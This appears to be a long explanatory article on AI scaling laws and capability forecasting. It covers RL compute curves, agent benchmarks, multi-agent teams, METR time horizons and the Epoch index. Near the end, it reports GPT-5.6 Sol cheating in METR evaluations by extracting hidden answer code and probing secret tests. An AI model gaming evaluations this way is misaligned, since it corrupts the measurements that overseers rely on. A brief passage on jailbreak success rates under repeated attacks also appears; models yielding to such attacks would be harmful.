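In the longest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the larger batch size and extended it to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The later measurements closely followed both curves.

This is less impressive than the amount of compute suggests. According to the fitted constants, the first model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The pass rate could rise by at most 3 percentage points in the second half of the run, so even a prediction of no further progress would have been close.

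The estimated ceiling still depended on the choice of curve. When the team fitted a power law with an adjustable ceiling to the same data, the estimate was 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, instead of the usual 1,500, lowered it to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 with either cutoff, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

Doubling the compute of a single run is also a much shorter extrapolation than the thousandfold one OpenAI made for GPT-4. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that links reinforcement learning to model size and pretraining compute. For now, a developer has to start training a model before they can predict where its pass rate will level off.

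*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar range. Its extrapolations were reliable up to twice the fitted compute for mathematics and for average scores, but less consistent for coding and planning. It also tested a simpler law in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both laws explained more than 99% of the variation in the fitted data on average, which is unsurprising because the middle of a sigmoid is almost straight. When B is 1.92, a straight line through the midpoint differs from the sigmoid by at most about 4% of the total gain between half of M and twice M. At ten times M, the line predicts 160% of the possible gain and the sigmoid predicts 99%. Most developers with modest budgets stop before the curve flattens, so their data can't show which law is right.

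High scores on the held-out problems, which came from the same collection as the training problems, may not carry over to other tests. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on separate tests had stalled.

### Does more thinking help?

In their standard training runs, Khatri and colleagues interrupted the model after at most about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and told it to answer. Raising the limit for reasoning and answer together from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens gave the higher ceiling in the table, but training took much longer to approach it. The fitted constants imply that at 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard run reaches 97% of its possible gain and the run with the longer limit reaches 66%. The longer limit applied throughout training, so the result doesn't show how much a finished model would gain from extra time on a question.

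Long reasoning could also damage training. When 10% to 15% of solutions hit the length limit and were cut off, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. The team's version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable in this way after 6,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid cannot predict such a collapse, but the share of cut-off solutions gives some warning.

Researchers have also measured how trained models improve when they use more compute per answer, through repeated attempts, searches among partial solutions or longer chains of reasoning. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review this work in *EdgeBench* and conclude that it covers too few tasks and subjects to establish a general law.

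### Agents that work for twelve hours

Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, looked for such a law in agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly acts, for example by running a program, and responds to the results. Their benchmark, EdgeBench, has 134 tasks, including scientific data analysis, software engineering, mathematical proofs and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task.

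The agents worked for at least 12 hours on each task. They could test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which returned a score or other feedback. The table gives the average of the best score reached so far, out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
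| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The team fitted the same kind of sigmoid as Khatri and colleagues, with a starting score of zero and time in place of compute. The curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average. Opus 4.8 gained less with each doubling of time, with 6.7 points from two to four hours and 4.1 from four to eight. GLM-5.1 gained about 4.5 points from each of these doublings, so its ceiling is hard to estimate from these data.

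A close fit is weak evidence here because an average of best scores can only rise and tends to be smooth. Across all the time spans the team studied, the sigmoid had a typical error of 0.39 points, while three other S-shaped curves had errors of 0.40. A straight line in the logarithm of time fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.72. The data support an S-shaped curve, but they don't favor this particular equation over the other three.

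The better test used the first 6.5 hours of each 12-hour run to predict scores for the rest. The typical error was below 1 point for all five models, but scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth and twelfth hours, so this was again a short extrapolation. Still, it worked for models from four developers, which makes it broader evidence than a fit to one model family. The team also fitted runs of up to 72 hours, but on only 18 tasks and two models, and did not report forecasts for them.

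Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each worth part of the score. They assume that every achievement an agent has unlocked makes related ones easier to unlock. If x is the unlocked share of the attainable score, progress depends both on x, which the agent can build on, and on 1 − x, which is left to gain:

dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Solving this equation gives a sigmoid in the logarithm of time t, with steepness β. The logarithm appears because the team assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount an agent has to search through. Nobody has observed these networks, and the team acknowledges that the law may fail when tasks have strong bottlenecks.

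Individual runs were much less regular than the averages. One GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps. Only 27 of those versions raised the best score by 0.1 points or more. EdgeBench's curves track the best score so far, so they can't show when a later version was worse than an earlier one.

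The curve also depends on how an agent spends its time. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, but only 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and only the best counted. On a set of 42 tasks, it scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours when it could keep 1 million tokens of text in view instead of 200,000. That gain is larger than its 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 in the table. GPT-5.5 had room for only 256,000 tokens, so the ranking may partly reflect the set-up.

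### Does learning speed double every three months?

Zhu and colleagues found that newer models learn faster than older ones, not that an agent learns faster the longer it works. Progress slows within a run. Opus 4.8, for example, gained only 0.4 points between the tenth and twelfth hours. *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, misdescribes the result by saying that agents can double their learning speed every three months by interacting with real-world environments.

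To compare models, the team chose 18 tasks on which all the models scored similarly at the first attempt, to reduce the effect of prior knowledge. It defined learning speed as the points gained in the first two hours. That gain was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as for GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Eightfold growth in 221 days is one doubling every 74 days. A line through the two best models at each release date gives a doubling time of about three months. Newer models also improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, so their faster gains did not come only from making more attempts.

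This is a trend over calendar time, not a scaling law in compute or working hours. The team fitted it to less than a year of releases and did not test it on later models. The trend cannot continue indefinitely on the same tasks, because an agent cannot gain more points than are available.

### When do more agents make results worse?

Developers can also spend more compute by having several agents work on the same task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work alone and the system joins their results. Centralised teams have an agent that assigns and checks the work, decentralised teams debate among themselves, and hybrid teams do both. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

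| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
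| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Teams did best when they could divide the work. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting, but a team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see.

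The comparison gave each system the same total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns, using some 670 tokens per turn, while hybrid teams took 44 turns, with about 110 tokens per turn. Adding agents could therefore make results worse even if every message was useful, because messages left fewer tokens for solving the problem.

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 20 parameters, including model capability, the number of tools and the amount of communication. It explained 37% of the variation in scores on combinations left out of the fit. A version with only 4 parameters explained 36%, so the detailed measures of teamwork added little. The regression was more useful for choosing between systems, picking the best of the five for 87% of the left-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice. However, these combinations came from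 the same six benchmarks used in the fit, and the regression predicted scores poorly on a benchmark that was left out entirely.

The paper's best-known rule is that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule was right in 15 of 16 cases on the two coding benchmarks. But on Workbench, a single agent scored 62.9% and decentralised teams still did better. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests, because the regression term for the rule is no longer significant after a correction for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. A related term remains significant, but it shows only that teams score higher on benchmarks where single agents also score higher.

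Teams may look better when developers care more about time than compute. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compares a single agent with agents that can hire others, in 784 runs on 49 EdgeBench tasks. The single agent led for about the first 0.4 hours, while the teams were hiring and planning. After 12 hours, its average score was 0.185, compared with 0.192 for teams with two hires and 0.198 for teams with four. The advantage is small, and because the comparison is based on equal elapsed time, teams working in parallel could use more compute than the single agent.

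## Why are averages over many tasks easier to predict than single tasks?

Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error over 17 tests to within 1 percentage point. But when Lourie and colleagues examined all 46 tests from the same experiments individually, only 18 improved along a predictable line. Both findings can be true because averaging cancels some prediction errors and blends sudden gains into a gradual curve. Averaging can also change the formula that the results follow.

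### Errors that cancel

Suppose the errors in predicting single tests are independent and have a typical size of σ (the standard deviation of the errors). Some predictions will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the typical error of an average over n tests is σ/√n. With 100 tests and a typical error of 5 points on each, the average would be off by about 0.5 points.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

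σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.2, the average over 100 tests would be off by 2.3 points, and adding more tests could never bring the error below 2.2. A wrong forecast of the model's loss makes errors correlated in this way because it pushes the predictions for most tests in the same direction.

Bhagia and colleagues list several reasons why a test may be hard to predict, including too few questions and questions that are too difficult for small models. Averaging helps with the first problem because the random errors on different short tests are independent and partly cancel out. It helps much less with the second. If small models score at chance on ten tests that larger models later do well on, the predictions for all ten will be too low, and so will their average.

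The table shows the errors in Gadre and colleagues' predictions for their model with 6.9 billion parameters, as a percentage of its true error rate.

| Test | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on C4 | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.7% | 79.6% | 82.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 5.2% | 29.0% | 26.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 8.4% | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| LAMBADA | 14.4% | 15.0% | 16.6% |
| Average of 17 tests | 0.05% | 0.14% | 2.94% |

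Averaging over 17 tests would shrink independent errors by a factor of √17, or about 4. The four single-test errors for RedPajama have a mean of 13%, so an error of around 3% for the average would be unsurprising. The actual error of 0.05% is probably partly luck, although these four tests may also be harder to predict than most of the 17 (one of the four, OpenBookQA, is not among the 17). When the team left its 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error for the average rose to 10.64%, because the fit had to extrapolate much further and averaging could not make up for that.

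A single task can be easier to predict than an average that includes it. *Signal and Noise* (2025) predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's performance on 30 tasks and on averages over groups of tasks, such as mathematics and code, and found that some single tasks were easier to predict than the averages. This can happen when some tests are much noisier than others. If one test has a typical error of 1 point and three others have 6, and the errors are independent, the average of the four has a typical error of 2.6 points. Someone interested in the ability measured by the first test would do better to use that test alone.

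Averages can also be predictable because scores on some of the tests in them hardly change. Gadre and colleagues report that their results still hold when they include tests such as MMLU, on which their models scored close to chance. Including a test on which every model scores near chance adds little error or information to the average.

### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

A second explanation, based on sudden gains instead of random errors, comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes that a language model learns many separate skills, called quanta, such as knowing a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. The model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Each skill arrives suddenly but helps with only a small share of tokens, so the average loss falls smoothly.

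The power law comes from how often text calls for each skill. Number the skills from the most to the least frequently used, and suppose that the k-th skill helps with a share of tokens equal to

pₖ = k^(−(α+1))/Z,

where α is positive and Z makes the shares add up to 1. For simplicity, assume that each token depends on one skill. The loss on a token is b if the model lacks that skill and a if it has it. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

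Lₙ = a + (b − a)·(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that need a missing skill. For large n, it is close to the integral of k^(−(α+1))/Z from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/(αZ). The result is

Lₙ ≈ a + ((b − a)/(αZ))·n^(−α),

a power law in the number of skills, with a as the irreducible loss. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

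Here the reducible loss falls with a smaller exponent for training text than for parameters, because each further skill is rarer than the last and takes more text to learn. Suppose a model needs to see τ examples of a skill to learn it. A text of D tokens contains about D·pₖ examples of skill k, so the last skill the model learns is skill n, for which D·pₙ = τ. It follows that n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

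To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for one subtask, which asked whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The most common subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat until the network had enough parameters or data, then dropped sharply. The average loss over all subtasks followed a power law.

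The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for several sizes of Pythia, a set of open language models. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. A typical token may depend on many skills, or models may improve gradually, without learning separate skills. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also tested only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops could come from differences between training runs, like those Zhao and colleagues later found.

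They then looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by how the model's parameters affected the loss on each. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing numerical sequences. If the groups correspond to skills, the size of the k-th largest group should shrink as k^(−(α+1)). The losses of the Pythia models gave α = 0.083, so they expected an exponent of −1.08, but they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, since the measurement would fit α = 0.35, the parameter exponent from the refitted Chinchilla law, at least as well.

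Chinchilla's constants also allow a stricter check of the quanta model. With α = 0.348, the model predicts an exponent for data of 0.348/1.348, or 0.26. The corrected fit gives 0.37, though the original, faulty fit gave 0.28, which is close to the prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes another model that predicts equal exponents for size and training steps, which it says is closer to published results.

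The original theory also treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead treats model size and the amount of unique text as a joint limit. The benefit of a larger model then depends on how much unique text is available, because repeating text does not add rare skills.

Even if the details are wrong, the theory shows how a smooth average can coexist with the emergent abilities described earlier. A test's score will jump if the test depends on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same scale, but it will rise gradually if the skills are spread widely along the list.

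### When averaging changes the formula

Repeated attempts provide a clearer case, because researchers can measure every problem separately. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. They call the share of solved problems coverage. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% coverage with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On a set of real software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

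Brown and colleagues found that coverage after k attempts often follows

coverage ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants. When coverage is high, this means that the share of unsolved problems falls approximately as a·k^(−b). But as the first section explained, the chance of failing one particular problem k times is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to variation in success rates between problems. Consider two sets of problems on which a model has an average success rate of 50% per attempt. If every problem in the first set has a success rate of exactly 50%, the chance of failing all of k independent attempts is 1/2^k. If the rates in the second set are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average chance of failing all k attempts is 1/(k + 1).

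| Attempts | Failure rate, all problems at 50% | Failure rate, rates spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 19 | 0.0002% | 5% |
| 99 | Practically 0% | 1% |

More generally, after k attempts a model will have solved nearly all problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The share left over is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is c·p^(b−1), that share is proportional to k^(−b). The exact calculation adds only a constant:

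average failure rate ≈ c·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function. A smaller b means more very hard problems and slower progress. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law for the average can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

This explains an exception in earlier experiments on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request that it is supposed to refuse. For most of the models, the average failure rate of repeated attacks fell as a power law. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it fell faster, because every request eventually succeeded within the allowed number of attempts and none was extremely hard. (A later section covers rare failures across millions of users.)

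If a model can never solve some of the problems in a test, its failure rate cannot fall below their share of the test. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach 100% on a set of school mathematics problems because one of the official answers was wrong.

Knowing where the power law comes from also makes it easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the distribution of success rates and calculate the curve from it, instead of fitting a line to the average results. If a model fails a problem 100 times, its exact success rate remains unknown, but the number of such problems indicates how much of the distribution lies below about 1%. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth that of the usual line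 fit. The method still has to assume a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution, so a few impossible problems could make its long-range predictions too optimistic.

High coverage is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. A computer can check a program by running tests, but most mathematics questions have no such check. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

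### Summarising many models with a few numbers

A law that predicts average performance from compute usually holds only for models trained in the same way. Falcon-7B and Qwen1.5-4B, two open models, used almost the same training compute, about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Qwen scored 57% on MMLU to Falcon's 28%, but Falcon led on HellaSwag, 78% to 72%. Neither compute nor a single measure of ability can explain both results.

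These scores come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which collected the results of 77 existing models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The paper applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first component, a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

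Their law has two steps. In the first, training compute C determines a model's capabilities S, a short list of numbers:

S = θ·log C + ν.

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. In the second step, the capabilities determine accuracy on another test:

accuracy = σ(β·S + c),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The constants β and c depend on the test but are the same for all families, so models from different developers can provide data for one curve. Ruan and colleagues note that Owen had also combined public models from different families in a 2024 study, but fitted their scores directly to compute despite these differences in efficiency.

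Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then tested the curves on 30 larger models. Their tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With dozens of models instead of a handful, the apparent jumps looked like steep but smooth sigmoids. The curves predicted the larger models' scores well, even when most of the models in the fit performed poorly. Predictions from compute alone were much worse.

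The team published its fitted curves in May 2024 and reports that their predictions later held up on 20 models released by September, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is stronger evidence than the original test, but the forecasts used the new models' scores on standard benchmarks as inputs. They show that results on one set of tests can predict results on another, not that the scores could have been predicted before the new models existed.

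The same method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models alone, and it gave programming ability a large weight. However, each of the two agent benchmarks had only one or two models in its test set. The method also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help larger models. For that analysis, 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so the method is practical for researchers who cannot train their own models.

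The components depend on which benchmarks go into them. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the scores, so benchmarks with a wide range of results have more influence. TruthfulQA scores vary relatively little, and a Pythia model with 70 million parameters scored 47.5% on it, above Llama-2-70B's 44.9%. Three components can explain 97% of the total variation and still miss much of what is specific to such a test. The researchers also warn that their law does not account for test questions that leaked into training data, or for differences between models of the same family.

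Later work supports the general approach more than the idea of a single law. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) concludes that observational laws predict scores better than laws based on compute or model size. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also explains scores with a few underlying abilities, but finds that each skill has its own pattern, which varies between benchmarks and model families.

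The link between compute and scores can also change over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, fitting its upper edge of performance to earlier models and testing it on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the edge was within 2 percentage points of what the fit implied. In mathematical reasoning, the edge kept rising, so a law fitted to older models would have underestimated newer ones.

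### Which ability comes next?

Ruan and colleagues suggest using their first component as a general score for comparing models, much like Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which the next section covers. They found that it distinguishes models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute, whereas single benchmarks tend to be too hard for small models or too easy for large ones. But because the score summarises many abilities, it cannot be used to predict which of them will improve.

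An average over 100 tests rises from 50% to 51% if every test improves by 1 point, but also if one test goes from 0% to 100% while the others stay the same. GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% in three-digit addition would have raised such an average by only 0.72 points. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average over 17 tests to within 1 point, but they could still have been off by 17 points on one of them. Ganguli and colleagues also point out that the tasks people measure are not the only ones that matter, and an ability that no test covers does not affect the average.

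Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a new skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. If the quanta model is right, this frequency determines the skill's place in the order of learning. But nobody has a full list of skills to rank, and Michaud and colleagues' method for finding them needed so much computation that they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside the embeddings.

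## How reliable are trends in capability over time?

Although an average over many tests can't show which ability will come next, people use such averages to predict when AI will reach a given overall level. They plot a measure of capability against each model's release date and extend the line. The best-known measures are the time horizon, from the non-profit METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen steadily for years, but forecasts based on them differ widely.

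### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. It is not how long the model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

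Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A very short one is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about 3 seconds. A long one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. The method has four steps:

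1. Skilled people attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.)
2. An agent built on the model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%.
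4. They repeat this for many models and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date.

The curve in the third step is

p = σ(β·(log h − log t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. For p to be 80%, β·(log h − log t) must equal log 4, so a flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter. With a factor of 5, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

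These percentages are averages over tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How much does the fitting window matter?

Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to 12 leading models, whose horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be hard for AI lowers all the horizons together.

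The line is a trend over calendar time, not a scaling law in compute, so it also reflects better algorithms, data and software for running agents. It can't be used to predict when progress in one of these, or growth in spending, will slow.

The slope also depends on which tasks and models are included. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. On the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019 and 89 days for those since 2024.

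Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on these tasks. The table projects that horizon one year ahead at each rate.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

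A recent window is better for detecting a change of pace, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual result can shift the slope. Estimates from the two longer windows have been fairly stable. Poleg's *Old/New* reports doubling times from METR's later fits, which include models up to April 2026, of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted constants from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). A 20% reduction would cut Opus 4.5's horizon to 256 minutes and the three projections to 16, 29 and 73 hours. Choosing a different window changes the projections much more.

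### What did METR measure next?

The next models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take 16 months. The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

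Cheating has made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimated time horizon is higher if such attempts count as successes rather than failures. Depending on how they were treated, METR's estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings.

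*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

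This allows a rough check of the projections. Astra came out in September 2026, about nine months after Opus 4.5. By then, the three doubling times would have given horizons of about 14, 24 and 48 hours, compared with about 40 hours in a working week. The result is evidence against the slowest projection, but it can't settle the choice between the other two, because the tasks have changed and the uncertainty for a single model is large.

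METR also tested judgement in the update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a one-week horizon on programming tasks therefore can't do every kind of work that takes a person a week.

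### Are human hours a good measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers it a mistake to rate their difficulty by how long people take. A task can take a person hours because it is tedious, for example, yet be easy for a machine. Still, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time people take explained about 80% of the variation in models' success rates. Length is a useful guide to difficulty on these tasks, even though some tasks are much harder for models than others of the same length.

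Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group of people. Most of them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. How much this matters depends on the kind of error it causes. Suppose the true length of a task is T = c·tᵞ, where t is METR's figure. The true horizon H is then related to METR's horizon h by

log H = log c + γ·log h.

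If people in general take twice as long as METR's testers, c is 2 and γ is 1. Every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. If that ratio changes with task length, γ differs from 1 and the doubling time is divided by γ. With γ = 0.8, for example, a doubling time of 131 days becomes 164 days.

Something similar may have happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the people who estimated task lengths for SWE-bench underestimated how long the easier repairs take, which would make growth look too fast.

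The level of the time horizon also depends on whose completion times METR uses. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched what would be expected from the contractors' times. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

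Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. They are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of the longer tasks using 16 features like these. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance on both improved at a similar rate. This supports the slope of the trend within METR's task set, though even the messier tasks in it were scored automatically.

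In May 2026, Marcus added in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate gives no information about reliability. Kwa and colleagues had found that reliability on their tasks was also improving. The 80% horizon was shorter than the 50% horizon but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days. The gap between the two can still be large. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

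### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more than software. It combines results from many benchmarks, although most models have taken only some of them. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. It chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores with

score = σ(a·(C − D)).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50% on it. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. The method is similar to the way Ruan and colleagues used principal components to get a general score, but it works better when results are missing or benchmarks have become too easy.

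The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. A point does not correspond to a fixed gain on any test. If a is 0.1, a gain of 15 points raises a score of 50% to 82%, but raises a score of 95% only to 99%.

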